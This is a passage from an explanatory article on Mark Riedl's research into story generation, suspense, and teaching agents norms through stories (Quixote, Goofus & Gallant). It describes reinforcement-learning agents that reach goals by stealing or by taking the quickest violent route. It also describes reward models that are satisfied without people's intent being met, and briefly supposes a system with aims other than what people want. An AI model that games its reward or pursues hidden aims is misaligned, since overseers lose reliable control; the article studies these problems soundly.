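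They proposed adding a memory for names and objects, and using reinforcement learning to steer a story toward a goal. The lab pursued the second idea in a 2019 paper by Pradyumna Tambwekar and others, included in ML Anthology's list of Riedl's papers, on using reward shaping to control the plots a neural network generates. Ammanabrolu and others returned to expanding events into sentences in a 2020 paper.

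### What language models changed

Large language models made much of this design unnecessary. They learn from so much text that they can handle a ranch hand from Patagonia without first replacing him with a general category, and they can take a long stretch of the story into account. They also write fluent sentences directly, so they don't need a separate network to translate events into text.

*Neural Story Planning* (2022) addresses the oldest problem with planners, which is that someone has to list the characters, places and possible actions in advance. Its planner builds a plot out of causal links, as IPOCL does, but uses GPT-J-6B, an openly available language model, to generate events and what must be true before each of them. The causal links are only as reliable as the model's output, whereas a traditional planner could guarantee that a plot made sense by the rules its author had written.

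### Suspense

Brian O'Neill, Riedl's doctoral student from 2008 to 2013, wrote his dissertation on suspense. With Riedl he built *Dramatis* (2014), a program that estimates how much suspense a reader will feel. It draws on the psychological idea that readers look for a way out when a hero is in danger, and feel more suspense when the chances of escape seem poor. The program reads a formal description of the story and uses a model of memory to track what the reader has in mind. It then searches for a plan that would save the hero and estimates how likely a reader would think it is to succeed. Its output corresponded to readers' ratings in three story domains, but someone first had to translate each story into the program's notation.

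Suspense remained one of Riedl's interests after language models arrived. In a podcast interview, TWIML AI's *AI Storytelling Systems with Mark Riedl* (2021), he discussed programs that predict what an audience expects to happen next, which he hoped to use to create suspense. Xie and Riedl later tried to create suspense with a large language model in *Creating Suspenseful Stories* (2024). They asked 90 people to compare pairs of stories, one with clues that the hero was about to fail and one without. Of these people, 57.9% found the version with clues more suspenseful, 10.9% found the other version more suspenseful, and the rest saw no difference.

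Recognizing suspense is a separate problem for language models, and it matters to anyone who wants software to comment on a draft. *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* (Matlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), on which Riedl was the last author, repeated four psychology experiments with language models in place of the human readers. The material included James Bond excerpts, American and Hungarian short stories, a story researchers had written to build and release tension, and E. T. A. Hoffmann's *The Sandman*. Ten openly available models rated the passages on the original numerical scales, three times each. When a story came in parts, the models saw one part at a time, so they could not look ahead.

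The models' numerical ratings often differed considerably from the human readers' averages. Matlin and colleagues then checked only whether each rating fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint as the readers' average.

| Material | Average accuracy of the models | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| James Bond excerpts | 100% | 100% |
| American and Hungarian short stories | 74% | 100% |
| Story written for an experiment, 12 parts | 69% | 78% |
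| *The Sandman*, 65 parts | 81% | 86% |

The perfect score for James Bond means little because human readers had rated every version of those excerpts above the midpoint, so a program that labeled everything suspenseful would also have scored 100%. The scores for *The Sandman* may have a similar weakness. Llama 2 7B, one of the two smallest models, scored 83% there, above the average, although its numerical ratings were the furthest from the readers'.

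The models were fairly good at detecting whether suspense rose or fell from one passage to the next. They were much less reliable at the points where it changed direction, which often matter most to writers. They also missed passages that seem harmless alone but are tense because of earlier events. Prompting them to rate each passage "in relation to the storyline so far" made no significant difference.

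In another experiment, the researchers altered the text in 11 ways, including shuffling sentences, swapping words for their opposites, adding typos and putting passages into a simple cipher. They expected these changes to reduce suspense for human readers, because working out the text leaves less attention for worrying about the hero. Most changes moved the models' average suspense ratings by less than a point. Changing the characters' names or inserting irrelevant sentences sometimes raised the ratings.

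Matlin and colleagues conclude that the models do not process suspense as people do. This is plausible, especially given the results on passages that depend on context, but the damaged texts are weaker evidence than they may seem. No human readers rated them, so the models' ratings were compared with what psychological theory predicts. A model that can understand text despite typos might also rate a damaged version the same as the original because it has recovered the same story. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, which may not make the same mistakes.

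The experiment tests how changes to a model's input affect its output. It doesn't show how the model arrives at a rating, which is a question for mechanistic interpretability, one of Riedl's newer interests.

### Games and personalized stories

Several of Riedl's other doctoral students worked on games or on adapting stories to players. Hong Yu, who was in the lab from 2011 to 2015, treated directing an interactive story as a recommendation problem. Yu's system recommended the next plot point for a particular player. Yu and Riedl published the method in a journal in 2014, and it became part of Yu's dissertation on personalized drama management.

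Alexander Zook joined the lab in 2011 and worked on programs that design games. In a 2014 paper, he and Riedl used a program to generate game mechanics, the rules that determine what a player can do and what happens as a result. They also studied how to adjust a game's difficulty to a player over time.

Guzdial, who started his doctorate in 2014, published a method with Li and Riedl in 2017 for learning a game's engine, the software that applies its rules, from video of the game. Like Scheherazade, the program learns from examples what a designer would otherwise have to specify.

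Kristin Siu studied human computation games, in which people do useful work, such as labeling data, by playing. These games have to entertain players without lowering the quality of their work. In 2016, Siu and Riedl examined different ways of rewarding players, and the following year they worked with Guzdial to compare single-player and multiplayer versions.

According to Riedl's vita, O'Neill had become an assistant professor at Western New England University by 2017. Some of the lab's former master's students had gone to work at companies including Electronic Arts, Facebook and Yahoo.

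## Teaching agents acceptable behavior, and Riedl's public views

Scheherazade learned how familiar situations unfold so that it could tell stories about them. By 2016, Riedl and Brent Harrison, a postdoctoral researcher in his lab, were using the same kind of knowledge to train agents. An agent rewarded only for reaching a goal may reach it in ways people would find unacceptable, and nobody can list all of those ways in advance. Stories seemed a promising source of guidance because their writers tend to show how they expect others to behave.

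Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, called the broader aim "machine enculturation", meaning teaching computers a society's norms, customs, values and etiquette. He wrote that humanity has no user manual to scan into a machine but does have its collected fiction. In WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Harrison gave a more practical reason for using stories, which is that they are plentiful, while teaching values by demonstration would take a great many demonstrations.

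Riedl also recognized that published stories make awkward training material. Writers leave out what their readers already know, and a news report about a bank robbery focuses on what made that robbery unusual. A program could read many such reports without learning what most robberies have in common. He and Harrison therefore began with the simple accounts, written by paid workers, that Scheherazade had used.

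### How Quixote works

Riedl and Harrison introduced the Quixote system in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). Harrison and Riedl's *Learning From Stories* (2016) explains how Quixote turns stories into a reward.

Quixote first uses Scheherazade's method to combine the workers' accounts into a plot graph. It then works out the stories the graph allows and arranges them in a tree. The tree branches wherever a story could continue in more than one way, and each path from the root to the end of a branch is one complete story.

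Quixote next connects events in the stories with actions in the agent's world. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use the word, and adds these lists together to represent a sentence. It then compares every sentence describing an event with the label of every available action. If the sentences' average similarity to a label is high enough, Quixote matches the event to that action. It drops events that match no action.

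During training, the agent earns points when it performs an action that matches the next event on some branch, and it then moves along that branch. It loses a point for any other action. Because the agent keeps track of its place in the story, it can't earn points forever by walking in and out of the same building. Stories rarely mention every step, so the agent uses trial and error to find the missing steps between events.

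A made-up example shows how such rewards can change behavior. An agent sent to fetch medicine gets 20 points for bringing it home and loses 1 point per step. Stealing the medicine takes 8 steps, for a total of 12 points. Going to the bank, waiting in line and paying takes 16 steps, for a total of 4, so the agent learns to steal. If withdrawing money, waiting in line and paying each earned 5 points, the honest trip would total 19 and theft would still total 12. With only 2 points for each, the honest trip would total 10, and the agent would go back to stealing.

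The agent pays because paying earns more reward. It is never taught that theft is wrong, which is an obvious objection to describing the method as teaching values. Riedl later distinguished two kinds of value alignment in a talk on August 10, 2017, summarized in the National Academies' *Challenges in Machine Generation of Analytic Products from Multi-Source Data* (2017). The strong kind would prevent a robot from ever harming people, intentionally or not, and he thought it nearly impossible. The weak kind, which he considered more reasonable, would produce systems that share human values and behave accordingly. Quixote addresses the behavior, but watching an agent buy medicine cannot show whether it shares those values.

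### The pharmacy and the bank

In *Towards Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested the idea in Pharmacy World, a simple map of squares with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent had to bring home either weak drugs, which it could buy with money alone, or strong drugs, which also required a prescription. It could steal what it needed instead. Each medical examination had a 25% chance of failing to produce a prescription.

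The actual rewards differed from the example above. The agent received 10 points for each new story event, scaled by the share of stories that included it, and lost 1 point in any other state. After 200,000 practice runs, it went to the clinic, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic gave it no prescription, it tried the doctor after visiting the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. It did not steal in any of these cases.

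This was a much smaller achievement than the publicity suggested. Georgia Tech's news release *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) described Quixote as training robots to read stories. In Pharmacy World, Harrison and Riedl drew the plot graph by hand and matched its events to the simulation themselves, so the agent did not read any stories. The agent also could not wait in line, although the Office of Naval Research, which helped pay for the work, used waiting patiently in line as an example of what Quixote would reward. Harrison and Riedl expected that an agent rewarded only for getting the strong drugs would steal them, but they did not report training one for comparison.

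Their test in *Learning From Stories* was more demanding. It used a simulated bank with 97 possible actions and the 60 bank robbery accounts that Li had collected for Scheherazade. The program controlled John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. This time Harrison and Riedl tried rewards without stories. When they rewarded any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he took anything. When they rewarded John for leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left without dealing with Sally.

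With story rewards and events matched by hand, the characters acted out a robbery that followed one of the learned plots. The researchers then used Quixote to do the matching, with three minimum levels of similarity. Before this matching, there were about 350,000 plots, most slight reorderings of one another.

| Minimum similarity | Distinct plots left | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | A plausible robbery in which the police play no part |
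| 0.7 | 52 | Close to the result with events matched by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | An odd robbery in which showing Sally the gun counts as many different events |

All three results counted as successes because Harrison and Riedl measured only whether the completed events formed one of the training plots. They acknowledged that most people would probably find the third result unnatural. They did not ask anyone to judge the behavior, so the test shows that the rewards steer an agent toward the stories but provides little evidence of how acceptable the result looks.

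The bank robbery example also makes the difference between conforming and being good unusually clear. An agent that has perfectly learned what it was taught threatens a teller with a gun, because people expect this in a story about a bank robbery.

### Villains, cultures and missing situations

On February 26, 2016, Ira Flatow, host of the American radio program Science Friday, raised the problem of villains with Riedl. Flatow suggested that anyone who learned about life from television would think it was all shooting. According to the show's transcript, *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl replied that learning systems pick up the patterns they see most often. He said that antiheroes are a small minority in a society's stories as a whole and that villains tend to get what they deserve, so a system should in theory learn that some behavior leads to bad outcomes.

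This reply works only if common behavior is also approved behavior. Fiction contains much violence, some of it by heroes, and Riedl himself had pointed out, when discussing news reports, that stories favor the unusual. Quixote did not test the reply, because it could not tell a hero from a villain and relied on its writers to describe people behaving as they should.

In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It to Read*, Riedl opposed selecting suitable stories for AI systems. "As soon as you're curating", he said, the curator claims to know better than society what is right. He wanted to include everything available in a culture, from the Bible to science fiction, and let the system find the average. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told the magazine that he saw no way to avoid filtering, because developers make judgments at every stage. Moreno's argument is stronger, since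 deciding which stories belong to a culture already involves selection. By his 2017 talk, Riedl was saying that different cultures would need different agents and that someone would have to decide what an AI system reads.

A further objection is that stories cover only what their writers thought to mention. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), by researchers outside the lab, suggests that stories may lack the detail needed for sophisticated behavior such as driving. Harrison and Riedl's answer to such gaps was to have the agent fill them by trial and error. This works for finding a route to the pharmacy, where the missing steps are morally neutral. But how closely to follow another car is itself a matter of acceptable behavior, and a story about driving to work is unlikely to specify it.

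The two never presented Quixote as a complete safeguard. They conceded in their first paper that "it may not be possible to prevent all harm to human beings", a passage quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Worried about killer robots?* (2016). They also thought the method best suited to robots that have limited purposes and need to work with people.

Riedl's lab later reduced the amount of storytelling required. In *Story Shaping* (2023), an agent learns from a single example story, which need not be complete or take place in the agent's own environment. The agent infers what the story's world is like and earns a reward for making its own environment resemble that world. Different stories can therefore lead the agent to act on different characters' preferences.

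### Learning norms from a comic strip

Another way to handle the missing situations was to train a program to recognize acceptable behavior in general. Spencer Frazier, at Georgia Tech, and Md Sultan Al Nahian, at the University of Kentucky, worked on this with Riedl and with Harrison, who had by then moved to Kentucky. They needed stories in which behavior was already marked as good or bad, and found them in *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The strip has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s.

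In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They replaced the two names with pronouns, so that a program could not just look for "Goofus", and labeled each sentence by who had performed the action. They used half the sentences for training and half for testing. BERT, an early language model, classified 90.8% of the test sentences correctly after this training and 61.4% without it. Twenty people given a similar task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. The program may have scored higher partly because it learned how the strip's writers phrase good and bad behavior.

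The researchers used two other collections to test the harder question of whether it had learned anything about norms elsewhere. One came from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, such as a man in debt who forges a friend's name. The other consisted of plot summaries from *Star Wars*, *Doctor Who* and other science fiction. Five people labeled each event, and the researchers discarded events whose labels differed too much.

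| Accuracy | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained only on the comic | 74.1% | 65.0% |
| XLNet, a similar model, trained only on the comic | 54.3% | 73.1% |
| BERT, with extra training on the new material | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| XLNet, with extra training on the new material | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| Always giving the more common label | about 74% | about 63% |

The last row is calculated from the paper's other scores, and it makes the transfer look weaker than Frazier and colleagues suggest. On *Plotto*, BERT was no more accurate than a program that gave every event the same label. Its answers did correlate with the human labels, so it had learned something, but the correlation was modest (0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of the unclear cases, where a machine would need guidance most, had also been removed before the test.

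The researchers acknowledged that the comic reflects American norms and said other societies could supply their own examples. They also pointed out that someone could swap the labels and train a program to prefer bad behavior, and that a single sentence often lacks the context needed to judge an action. Despite Riedl's earlier dislike of curation, they used only recent strips, because norms had changed since 1940, and removed racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*.

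### From judging sentences to choosing actions

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the comic-strip classifier to guide agents in three small text-based worlds. They compared an ordinary agent with several that took the classifier's opinion into account. In the most distinctive design, the agent first gives each available action a score *L*<sub>a</sub> based on the task. The classifier reads a description of the action and produces one number for how acceptable it seems and another for how unacceptable. The new score is

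*L*′<sub>a</sub> = *L*<sub>a</sub> × (*L*<sub>acceptable</sub> − *L*<sub>unacceptable</sub>),

and the agent picks its action using the new scores. The researchers call this policy shaping. Two simpler designs left the choice of action alone and multiplied the task reward by the classifier's output.

In one world, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest route involves beating an informant and shooting the robber. The ordinary agent learned to take that route. The two agents with modified rewards almost always took a longer one, which included doing the informant a favor and persuading the robber to surrender. The policy-shaping agent also preferred the longer route but was less consistent.

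In the post office world, a clerk earns points for stamping forms and gives up some by stopping to help people. Only the policy-shaping agent helped much, and it achieved about 40% of the best task score. The simpler designs probably failed in part because they multiplied the task reward by a judgment of the behavior. If helping a customer earns no task reward, the result is zero however favorable the judgment.

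The experiment shows that a judgment about text can redirect an agent, but this classifier was not a dependable source of such judgments. Its average confidence that annoying one's teammates was acceptable (0.345) was higher than its average confidence that it was unacceptable (0.218). Its scores also leaned toward acceptable for making fun of others and shooting the robbers, but slightly toward unacceptable for walking north. Fifty paid workers had supplied the descriptions of the actions, and the wording affected the results. With one of three sets of phrases, an agent in the superhero world mixed good and bad actions because the classifier misjudged some of them.

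Frazier and colleagues had named as the closest work to theirs a 2019 project by Daniel Ziegler and others, who trained the language model GPT-2 on human preferences. The main alignment methods of 2025 and 2026 descend from that approach. After a language model's initial training on text, including fiction, developers use reinforcement learning to favor responses that people, or other models applying written principles, rate as better. As in the Georgia Tech and Kentucky experiments, a trained model can supply the reward, and much of what the language model learns about norms comes from text that nobody wrote to teach them. But current scoring models can evaluate a whole conversation instead of one sentence, and developers decide what behavior they want instead of accepting the average of a culture's stories. In both approaches, a model may learn to earn high rewards without doing what people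 intended.

### Explaining actions in everyday language

Riedl's 2016 position paper also made an early case for explainable AI. He argued that any procedure can be told as a story, so a program could narrate why it acted and what would have happened otherwise. He expected people without technical training to find such explanations easier to follow.

Upol Ehsan, a doctoral student in the lab, worked on everyday-language explanations with Riedl, Harrison and others. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), they asked people to explain their moves while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They then trained a neural network on these explanations to explain an agent's moves in similar language. Participants in a user study rated the network's explanations above randomly chosen ones, and those in a second study tended to prefer the more detailed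 kind. Because the network learned what a person might say about a move, a convincing explanation did not necessarily describe the computation that produced the move.

### Riedl on AI risk

Quixote attracted attention in 2016 partly because Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had recently warned that AI could threaten humanity. Riedl told Vice that he did not believe in "Skynet scenarios", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He thought AI was more likely to do harm because it did not understand what harm was. On Science Friday he gave modest examples, such as a robot that cuts in line or insults someone while trying to be efficient.

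He was confident partly because he thought the technology of the time was unlikely to produce a general, sentient intelligence soon. These remarks are not a judgment on the far more capable systems of 2026. His research doesn't settle the matter either, because Quixote addressed an agent that misunderstands what people want. A test in a simulated pharmacy cannot show how a system would behave if it understood what people want but had other aims.

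In his 2017 talk, Riedl said that researchers were studying problems that would probably not emerge for at least five years. He expected agents to hold longer conversations and use commonsense knowledge within three to five years. This forecast was close, as ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Within ten years, he hoped to see more autonomous systems in social settings and ways to address broader safety concerns. When an audience member asked whether the robot or its owner should be held responsible for stolen medicine, Riedl said the question showed why the legal system had to be involved.

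### Riedl on jobs and creative work

Riedl's most recent public comments concern work. At Trek 60, a *Star Trek* convention held in Philadelphia on November 14 and 15, 2026, he joined a panel on AI in film and television with the other AI expert, Mark Dredze of Johns Hopkins University, and the actors Anson Mount, Tim Russ, Dominic Keating and Chase Masterson. Georgia Tech published an interview with Riedl about the panel on December 1.

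Asked on the panel which episode best exemplified AI, Riedl chose *The Ultimate Computer*, from the original series, in which a new machine takes over the running of the ship and the crew wonder what they will do if Starfleet no longer needs them. He compared them to today's software engineers and mathematicians, who face the prospect of a drastically smaller job market. He did not predict that this would happen. He pointed out that the ship's computer in *The Next Generation* can do most of the crew's jobs, but people have kept human expertise and decision-making anyway. He took this to mean that society has a choice. The series illustrates that choice, but it is not evidence that employers under pressure to cut costs would keep people in those jobs.

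Riedl said film producers were under "extraordinary pressure" to adopt AI and that actors were very worried about losing work. One example raised on the panel was Tilly Norwood, a fully AI-generated character, whereas earlier computer-generated characters often had a human performance behind them. He reported that some of the actors were still optimistic because AI could let more people make films. Others feared that generic material would drown out these new voices.

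Riedl thought AI might eventually produce film and television that audiences could not distinguish from human work. He thought visual art was getting closer but storytelling was "well behind", though he gave no measure for this. In his position paper ten years earlier, he had attributed the poor stories of neural networks to the complexity of human narratives, the difficulty of modeling causal connections between distant events, and the need for very large training sets, which language models have since had.

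Even if AI caught up, Riedl said, people might still value its work differently, because an artist gives up part of a finite life to make something, while a computer that produces a film in moments gives up nothing comparable. In 2016 he had imagined serial novels and television scripts generated on demand and tailored to each person's tastes. The two views are compatible, since someone can enjoy a made-to-order serial and still care more about a novel that took its author years. His story systems were not designed to measure how many people would pay extra for the novel.
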